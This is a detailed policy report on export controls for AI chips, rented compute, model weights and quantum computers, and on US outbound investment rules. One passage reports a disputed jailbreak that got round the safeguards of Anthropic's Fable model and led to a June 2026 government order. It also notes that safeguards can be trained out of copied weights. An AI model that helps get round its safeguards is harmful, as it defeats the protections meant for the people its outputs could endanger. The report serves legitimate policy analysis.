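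Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the change by arguing that controls should keep up with technology and that sales under these conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. President Trump made a similar argument in November 2026, telling reporters that only the most advanced chips needed restricting and that selling the others was "a good thing", as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the sales would give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and help it develop better AI models. This objection looks right as far as it goes. Laboratory tests of a chip's speed cannot show what a buyer in Shenzhen does with it two years later. Kessler's case also assumes that Chinese firms will keep buying American chips, and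 Beijing, which has been urging them to buy Chinese ones, can do a lot to prevent that.

The US government also collects money on chips sold to China. On 14 January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, defined to cover the H200 and the MI325X, and exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but a laboratory must test the chips on American soil, so every H200 for China has to enter the United States first. The importer then pays the tariff, which would be $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Taxing the chips as imports has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

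### Renting chips abroad

All these rules governed who could have a chip. Chinese-owned firms abroad had needed licences since October 2023, and BIS addressed them again in a May 2026 notice. But a Chinese firm could train a model on chips it did not own. For example, a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and let a customer in Beijing use them over the internet.

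BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or know-how. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, describes this guidance as widely cited. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but smuggling was hardly necessary because Chinese users could rent computing capacity instead.

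BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers that contain them, now needs a licence if they know that the destination is a data centre giving certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including in Britain. BIS decides applications case by case.

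The regulations give the threshold only in TPP, so a data centre has to convert it into hardware. For the H200 the sum is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, which is 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the line. National Law Review worked out the figures for other products:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of one unit | Units that exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
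| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An installation of 758 H200s is small by industry standards. In their servers, the chips draw about one megawatt before cooling, while BIS told exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The number is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer order each year without a licence, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low".

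The threshold seems less low given what a Chinese laboratory could do while staying under it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Those chips have the same TPP as the H200, so the cluster's total TPP was about 32 million. A firm that rented 757 H200s, which is under the threshold, could do the same amount of computing in roughly five months, because BIS limits how much a customer rents at any one time but not for how long. Leading models in 2026 take far more computing than V3 did, though, and the threshold is a serious obstacle to training them.

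BIS tried to stop operators from avoiding the threshold by splitting work between sites. "Linked data centres" count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. Two buildings in different countries with 400 H200s each for Chinese customers would together exceed the threshold if the operator ran them as one pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. As WilmerHale reads the rule, BIS adds up what all the covered companies use at a site, so eight Chinese tenants with 100 H200s each would also exceed the threshold. A Chinese firm that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators apparently would not exceed it.

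### What suppliers and data centres must do

The supplier's duty depends on its "knowledge", which under American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company selling servers to a data centre in Thailand must now collect evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply this evidence, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS included ownership so that companies could not avoid the controls through restructurings and spin-offs.

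According to Holland & Knight, a licence may also be necessary when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but is training AI models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. This could apply to a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H200s and builds a chatbot for a bank in Shanghai.

Data centre operators have duties too, even if somebody else imported the chips. Suppose a Brazilian operator buys 2,000 H200s for local customers and, a year later, wants to rent 900 of them to a Chinese firm. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer even though the chips have not moved, so the operator needs a licence first. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Chips in data centres inside the United States have never been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from those centres, so Chinese firms can apparently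 still rent chips there.

Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Chips already in transit when the rule came out fall under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

BIS made one narrow exception, for commercial recommender systems. The computing may be used only for tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, not for systems that generate anything new. An online shop could use the chips to pick which shoes to show a customer but not to write their description. The arrangement must also be reported to BIS.

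The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made a more contentious claim about its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says this requirement always covered a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. This test is separate from the new threshold. If a data centre has 1,000 H200s and lets 600 to a Chinese firm, those 600 total only 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but they make up 60% of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the supplier has needed a licence since 2023. BIS advises companies that got this wrong to report themselves.

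### Five more countries, and the chip factories

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from there to forbidden users. It will weigh each country's export controls and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved parties.

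American companies are exempt from most of these rules. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, no licence is necessary, but the seller must report to BIS every month. The report is due on the first business day of the next month and must list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a Malaysian data centre with Nvidia chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The exemption may make sense for enforcement, since an American firm has more to lose in an American court, but it also benefits the American cloud industry.

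BIS can add more countries. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the American export-control system, and Entity List designations for the people involved.

BIS closed some of the ways for foundries and packagers to overcome the presumption of January 2025. A statement of the transistor count, whoever makes it, is no longer enough if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of the five new countries or several dozen others that already faced chip controls. BIS must have approved the designer, or the designer must qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that designers from Israel cannot qualify as authorized. An Israeli start-up that has its AI chip made at TSMC therefore now needs a licence before TSMC can ship the chip anywhere, including to Israel, unless BIS has already approved the start-up.

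The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, with its tiers of countries and its control on model weights.

### Objections, support and first effects

Lawyers' main doubt is whether BIS has the power to regulate foreigners' access to controlled chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that power. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the Senate has not. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls did not apply to remote access.

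BIS can reasonably defend its position on new shipments and changes of use. It has long controlled what buyers do with American goods, and its regulations already define a transfer to include a change in an item's end use. Its position is weaker for data centres that were serving Chinese customers before November 2026 and continue to do so without any new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition their new licence would exempt them from.

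The reinterpretation of the 2023 rule is even harder to defend. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deals "contestable". National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. If BIS thought rentals were already illegal, it is hard to see why it wanted a new law against them.

Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and promised to protect China's interests. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade ministry had said that it welcomed investment in data centres but would not let anyone use the country to get round export controls. Malaysia and Singapore were both then looking into shipments linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

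People in Washington have more often complained that the controls are too easy to evade. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, welcomed the rule as an important step against loopholes that China had used for years. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, described it as closing off indirect access through smuggling or rentals. Their case is hard to dispute on consistency, since it made little sense to stop a Chinese laboratory from buying 10,000 of the best chips but let it rent them in Johor.

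Chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Before BIS announced the rule, Nvidia had said it would not supply customers who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports, from CNBC's coverage, that after the rule came out, companies selling Nvidia's chips told smaller cloud providers to drop all their Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. Some sellers were looking for new buyers for GPUs they had meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. A seller cannot easily monitor how much computing power a data centre in another country rents to each customer, and it risks prosecution if it guesses wrong. It is much easier to prove that a data centre has no Chinese customers than that it rents them less than 758 chips' worth of computing power.

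Nvidia now also requires partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The article also mentions that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot was apparently trying to rent chips in Europe, where BIS has added no new country-based licence requirement and only the 12 million threshold and the half-of-capacity test apply.

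BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it is already law, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated 3 December, describes the rule as BIS first issued it and mentions no amendment. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites are key issues that industry should consider commenting on.

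## How are AI models and quantum computers controlled?

AI models and quantum computers are harder to track than chips, which an exporter can count and trace to a buyer. A finished AI model is a file, and most customers use it over the internet without receiving a copy. Companies ship very few quantum computers, and a small number of physicists and engineers have much of the skill needed to build one. Governments that want to keep these technologies from China therefore end up regulating files, online services and laboratory staff, where export law is much less settled than it is for chips.

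### The control on model weights

A model with a trillion weights (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Training it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can also remove its safeguards with a little more training. The main argument for controlling weights is that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a Chinese laboratory that obtained the weights of a leading American model could avoid much of the effect of the chip controls.

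Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, such as Meta's Llama. The developer of a "closed" model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models under a new entry, 4E091, on the American control list. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). One Nvidia H200 working at full speed on 16-bit numbers would take about 3,200 years to do that many operations, and 10,000 of them would take about four months. The rule's main aim was to keep American AI out of weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

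The rule had large exceptions. Companies from the United States and close allies, including Britain, could send weights almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if they stored them securely. Open-weight models were exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations.

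The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also contains a foreign direct product rule, which extends the control to model weights produced abroad with US technology or tools. A Swiss laboratory that trained a large closed model in Zurich on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights to India. Further training or compressing the model would not have removed the control. BIS also told American cloud companies to ask certain foreign-owned customers who trained such models whether they meant to export them.

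The exemption for open models is the easiest part of the control to criticise. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish strong open-weight models, and each new best open model would have raised the level below which American closed models were exempt. The control could therefore protect only the lead of the best closed model over the best open one, whichever country the open one came from. But BIS had little choice, because a licence requirement has no effect on copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, and it made no sense to restrict a closed model that was worse than a freely available one.

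Enforcement is a more serious problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. An inspector can check a server's serial number against a shipping record, but model weights can be copied without moving the original file. Licensing rules also don't stop theft. The useful part of the 2025 rule was probably its storage conditions, because they would have made weights harder to steal.

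Nobody found out how well the control on model weights worked. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule burdened industry and had "stifled American innovation". But it did not formally repeal the rule, and Pillsbury wrote that this left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The weights entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with the foreign direct product rule for weights. No entry on the American control list now covers model weights as such, although the rules on forbidden users and uses remain.

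### The order to Anthropic, June 2026

Five months before that repeal, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter. Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos 5, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company had limited it to selected partners. Claude Fable 5 was a version for the general public with extra safeguards.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant switching the models off for every customer. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access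 too. The shutdown also affected ordinary users of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. A company that CNN identified as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It is unclear from the public record which account is right, because the government described its evidence to Anthropic only verbally and Anthropic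 had a commercial interest in playing the fault down.

The Commerce Department then retreated in two steps:

- **26 June:** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports. These were American companies and government agencies.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

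In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The order was a blunt way to deal with China, since it barred a nurse in Leeds as well as an intelligence officer in Beijing. It shut out people in Britain even though the country's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

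### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, the kind BIS had used to stop sales of the H20. After Bloomberg published it on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions the letter cited. One regulates military-intelligence uses by users from a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered all foreigners except lawful US residents, and it did not explain which military-intelligence use the models served. The other provision, which fits better, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

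Both provisions still apply only if there is an export. Emailing the weights to Shanghai would plainly have been an export by Anthropic. Letting a foreign employee in California work directly with the weights would probably count too, under the deemed export doctrine. But an ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, without ever seeing the weights or the source code.

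Harvard Law Review doubts that this "releases" the model's technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed export rule, although an engineer with enough time can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

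The government's best response is distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the same argument would apply to object code, which the regulations leave out. Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers reliably, which the two sides disputed.

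The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The weights entry would not have given the government a better basis for it, because the entry covered copies of a model rather than the use of one, and BIS had promised not to enforce it, though it was still in force. The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law.

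The US government can also get much of what it wants without a legal order. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards. Their case is strong, because foreign customers now cannot predict when an American model might become unavailable.

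### Qubits and error rates

The controls on quantum computers are more conventional, because they use lists and technical thresholds. The thresholds combine the number of qubits with how often operations on them go wrong.

A controlled-NOT gate, or C-NOT, is a basic operation on two qubits that flips one of them depending on the state of the other. Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 of these gates in a row. If each fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is about 37%. If each fails 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 90%. A small machine with accurate gates can therefore run longer calculations than a larger machine with less accurate ones.

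Engineers can spread one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones, using extra qubits to detect and correct errors. The most studied scheme works only if the physical qubits' error rate is below roughly 1%, and it needs fewer physical qubits as that rate falls.

Britain, the United States and the EU use the same scale. It counts physical qubits and lets larger machines make more errors before they fall outside the controls:

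| Physical qubits | Needs a licence if the C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | any rate |

Some of the best-known quantum computers fall outside the controls. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.33% on two-qubit gates. It would need a licence only if that error rate were about a third as high. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%, and would be controlled if it had two more qubits. The lists also leave out quantum annealers, which can have thousands of qubits but mainly solve optimisation problems.

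### The British, American and EU lists

Britain's controls took effect on 1 April 2024. BIS followed on 6 September with a rule whose title called it "consistent with" controls that international partners had already introduced (Semiconductor Industry Association, *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR*, 2024). BIS requires a licence for all destinations, with an exception for countries that have matching rules. The EU added its entries in November 2025.

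| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | April 2024 | September 2024 | November 2025 |
| Computers | 34 qubits or more, on the scale above | Same | Same |
| Refrigerators | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours | Same | Same |
| Know-how | For qubit devices and the parts that control and measure them | Same | Same; until November 2026, also for whole quantum computers |
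| Foreign staff | Generally no licence to share know-how inside Britain | Sharing can count as an export; a general licence covers staff from China and similar countries, with reports to BIS | No general licence requirement for sharing inside the EU |

Removing even a little heat near absolute zero is difficult, so the refrigerator threshold is higher than it looks. The Finnish manufacturer Bluefors has sold models rated at 250, 400 and 1,000 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin. Only the largest exceeds the threshold, so a university can still send a smaller one to a colleague abroad for a modest experiment. The British and American lists also match the EU's on low-temperature chips, amplifiers and wafer probes.

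The EU has since narrowed its control on know-how. According to National Law Review (2026), the EU's November 2026 update removed the technology for developing, producing or using a quantum computer from its general entry, but kept controls on the technology for making qubit devices and their control and measurement parts. Engineers in Munich can now talk more freely with a foreign customer about operating a complete machine than about making its qubits.

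### Unpublished reasons, and the effect on research

None of these governments published the analysis behind the number 34 or the error rates. In July 2024 *New Scientist* reported that Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands had adopted identical limits, and that the British government had refused its freedom of information request for the reasons behind them, citing national security. The French embassy in London gave the fullest reply. It said that scientific analysis supported the limits, that they marked a level likely to pose a cyber risk, and that they resulted from several years of negotiation at the Wassenaar Arrangement. It would not say who had done the analysis.

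Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computing company IonQ, told the magazine that he did not know where the figures came from. He guessed that governments wanted to restrict machines that ordinary computers cannot simulate. Simulating 34 qubits exactly means storing 2^34 numbers, about 17 billion, which takes around 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A single large server can hold that, so if simulation was the test, starting the controls at 34 qubits was cautious. Every additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so 50 qubits would need about 18 million gigabytes.

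Monroe objected that a machine can be impossible to simulate and still be useless, and that limits this low would stifle innovation. The thresholds are indeed far below the level of any known danger. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a widely used type of encryption would take just under a million qubits with an error rate of 0.1%. A government could reply that it has to control a technology before it becomes dangerous, because it cannot recover know-how that has left the country. That is a reasonable argument for controlling quantum computers early, but it is not a reason to keep the analysis secret. Without seeing the analysis, a company cannot tell whether governments will raise the limits as ordinary laboratory machines improve.

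For researchers, the controls on know-how matter more than those on machines. A British physicist needs a licence to email unpublished designs for a controlled qubit device to a collaborator in China, or to take them there on a laptop. The physicist generally does not need one to show the same designs to a Chinese colleague in Britain, unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction. The controls in all three places largely exempt published results and basic scientific research. They therefore mostly affect companies, and university groups whose work is close to a product.

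The American rule could have done much more harm to hiring because of the deemed export doctrine. BIS recognised that American quantum research depends on foreign talent and that requiring individual licences could hold it back. It instead issued a general licence that lets employers share controlled quantum know-how with staff from China, Russia and other countries of concern if they keep records and report to BIS. This eases the main worry about hiring, but an employer choosing between two equally good candidates may still prefer the one who requires no paperwork, and BIS could withdraw the general licence.

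Several companies also rent out time on their quantum computers over the internet, as data centres do with GPUs. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access covers only advanced chips and the equipment that contains them. WilmerHale describes it as an exception to BIS's older guidance on selling computing capacity, which apparently still applies to quantum computers. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy a controlled quantum computer may therefore be able to rent time on one, if the owner is willing.

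## What does the US Treasury's investment security office do?

The Treasury's Office of Investment Security deals with investment, which export rules do not cover. It reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for CFIUS and, since 2 January 2025, has also regulated American investment in Chinese technology through the Outbound Investment Security Program.

### Foreign money coming in

Companies can file a deal with CFIUS before it closes, but the office does not hear of every risky purchase in time. In 2022 MineOne, a majority Chinese-owned company, bought land within a mile of a Wyoming air force base that operates nuclear missiles, and ran cryptocurrency-mining computers on the land. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a member of the public, not from MineOne, and in May 2024 President Biden ordered the company to sell the land.

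A monitoring and enforcement team coordinates fines for buyers who break their conditions or mislead the committee, according to U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. In November 2024 the Treasury raised the basic maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million per violation. CFIUS can now also use subpoenas in more cases, including to ask about unreported deals, according to Mondo Visione's *US Treasury Issues Final Regulations To Sharpen And Enhance CFIUS Procedures*.

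The office has less control over investment leaving the US than over investment coming in. It normally learns of a lawful outbound deal only after it is complete, because the investor then has 30 days to report it.

### From failed bills to a Treasury rule

Congress first considered a system much closer to CFIUS, but for American investment abroad. In May 2021 Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Bob Casey, a Democrat, introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act. A committee of government departments would have reviewed American investments that moved critical production or know-how to rival countries, and the president could have blocked them. The bill covered far more than computing, including supply chains for goods such as medicines. The House put a version into a large industrial bill in February 2022, but Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act it passed that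 summer.

Cornyn and Casey then proposed a narrower version that only required investors to notify the government. The Senate adopted it by 91 votes to 6 in July 2023, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies, and negotiators dropped the amendment that December. Another attempt failed a year later, when the spending bill that contained it collapsed.

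In the Congressional Research Service's (2024) summary of the debate, opponents of these proposals said existing sanctions and export controls could deal with the risks. Supporters said that Chinese policy pushed American firms to hand over technology to Chinese competitors, and that only new measures could counter that policy.

Biden signed Executive Order 14105 two weeks after the Senate vote, using emergency powers so that he did not need Congress. He left the Treasury to define which deals in chips, quantum technology and AI to ban and which to monitor, and it published an outline the same day. The final rule of October 2024, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, records that 60 comment letters followed, many from business associations that wanted clearer definitions and a narrow scope. The rule, known as Part 850 from its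 place in the federal regulations, does not include the kind of review committee that Cornyn and Casey first proposed.

### Who must obey, and which deals count

The rule applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American partner at a London fund is therefore a US person, and so is a British banker while in New York for meetings.

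A US person must also report notifiable deals by any "controlled foreign entity" and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent banned ones. A foreign company or fund counts as such an entity if the US person holds more than 50% of its votes or of the voting power on its board, or acts as its general partner, managing member or investment adviser.

The target of the investment must be a "covered foreign person", which usually means a Chinese person or company working in one of the listed technologies. A company counts as Chinese if it has its legal seat, headquarters or principal place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A firm in Cambridge that designs AI chips would qualify if Chinese citizens without American citizenship or residence owned 60% of it.

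A company of any nationality can also be a covered foreign person if it has a stake, a board seat or certain contractual powers in such a Chinese firm, and more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs comes from such firms. The typical case is a Cayman Islands holding company that earns nearly all its money from a chip subsidiary in Shanghai. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) says this test has also created uncertainty for publicly traded multinationals.

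The rule covers more than buying shares. It includes:

- convertible notes and other rights to acquire shares later, and their conversion into shares;
- loans that give the lender a share of profits, a right to appoint directors or similar powers;
- joint ventures with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world;
- setting up or expanding a business in China that will work in a listed technology;
- some investments in foreign funds that the investor knows are likely to buy into such Chinese firms.

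Investors cannot protect themselves by failing to ask questions. Under the Treasury's rule, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, or having reason to know it. Mondaq's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) explains that the Treasury considers what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have found. A fund that buys into a Chinese AI company should at least ask how much computing power the company used to train its models, and have the answer written into the contract.

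### Banned and notifiable technologies

The Treasury sorts deals by what the Chinese firm does. Pillsbury tabulates the categories, which in shortened form are:

| | Banned | Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designing chips above the export-control performance limits; making advanced logic or memory chips; advanced packaging; the main design software and machines for this work; large supercomputers | Designing, making or packaging any other chip |
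| Quantum | Developing a quantum computer or making its critical parts; sensors for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use; certain quantum networks and communication systems | Nothing |
| AI | Systems meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use; any system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences | Other systems that could serve those uses by design; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots; any system trained with more than 10^23 operations |

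The manufacturing limits for chips, such as 16 or 14 nanometres for logic, largely match the export rules. The quantum ban is much stricter than the export rule. Export licensing starts at 34 qubits, but an American may not invest in a Chinese company that is developing a quantum computer of any size.

The three AI thresholds are far apart. A thousand Nvidia H200 chips working at full speed on 16-bit numbers would reach 10^23 operations in about 28 hours, 10^24 in 12 days and 10^25 in nearly four months. The Treasury set the lower limit for biological data because a model trained on genetic or protein sequences may help design dangerous organisms with much less computing power than a general chatbot needs.

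A model can fall below such limits and still compete with leading American models, as DeepSeek's V3 did when it came out in December 2024, a few days before the rule took effect. The company reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and that the model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the computing that would have triggered a ban. On the computing test alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek as long as it notified the Treasury.

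A deal that investors would otherwise only have to report is banned if the Chinese firm is on certain government blacklists, including the Entity List. An investor in a maker of ordinary car chips therefore has to check whether the firm is blacklisted, as well as what it makes.

### Exceptions and penalties

Several exceptions apply to investors who supply money and little else. Anyone may buy publicly traded shares, or shares in an investment fund registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A limited partner, who puts money into a fund but does not run it, is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund is contractually bound not to use the partner's money for covered deals. An American can also buy out a Chinese owner's entire interest in a business outside China. In rare cases, the Treasury can exempt a deal on national interest grounds.

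These exceptions do not apply if the investor obtains more than a minority shareholder's standard rights. In December 2025 the Treasury clarified that a shareholder with the ordinary right to nominate a director can still use the exception, but one with the right to appoint a director cannot, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*.

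The exception for public shares leaves a large gap in the outbound rule. BIS put Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, on the Entity List in January 2025, and a year later Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong. The rule would ban an American venture fund from buying into such a company privately and taking a board seat, but it lets an American pension fund buy the shares on the exchange. This makes sense if the danger is the help that American investors can provide, such as introductions to engineers, because a pension fund with 0.1% of the shares doesn't provide it. But strong demand for a company's shares lets it raise new capital more cheaply, and the Treasury gives that little weight in its reasoning.

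The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury can also force an investor to sell, and wilful violations can lead to prosecution.

So far the Treasury has announced one fine, of $200,000, against Amidi for its investment in Noematrix. Twice the value of the deal was about $185,000, so the higher limit of $377,700 applied, and Amidi paid a little over half of that. Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a well-known backer of start-ups. The Treasury found the investment through its own monitoring. It did not say which category the deal fell into, but Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests the one for AI that controls robots, which fits what Noematrix makes. The rule has no minimum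 deal size for notification, so even this small investment by a Chinese subsidiary had to be reported.

### Three funds and one Chinese company

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou sells customer-service software based on a model it trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The company is not on any blacklist. Three funds each offer $10 million for 5% of its shares and the right to appoint a director.

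The first fund is American, and the model was trained using between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, so the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the investment.

The second fund is British, but an American company holds 80% of the voting rights. The fund is not a US person, but it is a controlled foreign entity, so its American parent must send the notification. The American company would also have to do so if it owned no shares but acted as the fund's investment adviser.

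The third fund is wholly British, with British owners, managers and money. It owes the Treasury nothing.

If the company had trained its model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the differences between the funds would matter much more:

| | Model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| American fund | May invest and must notify | May not invest |
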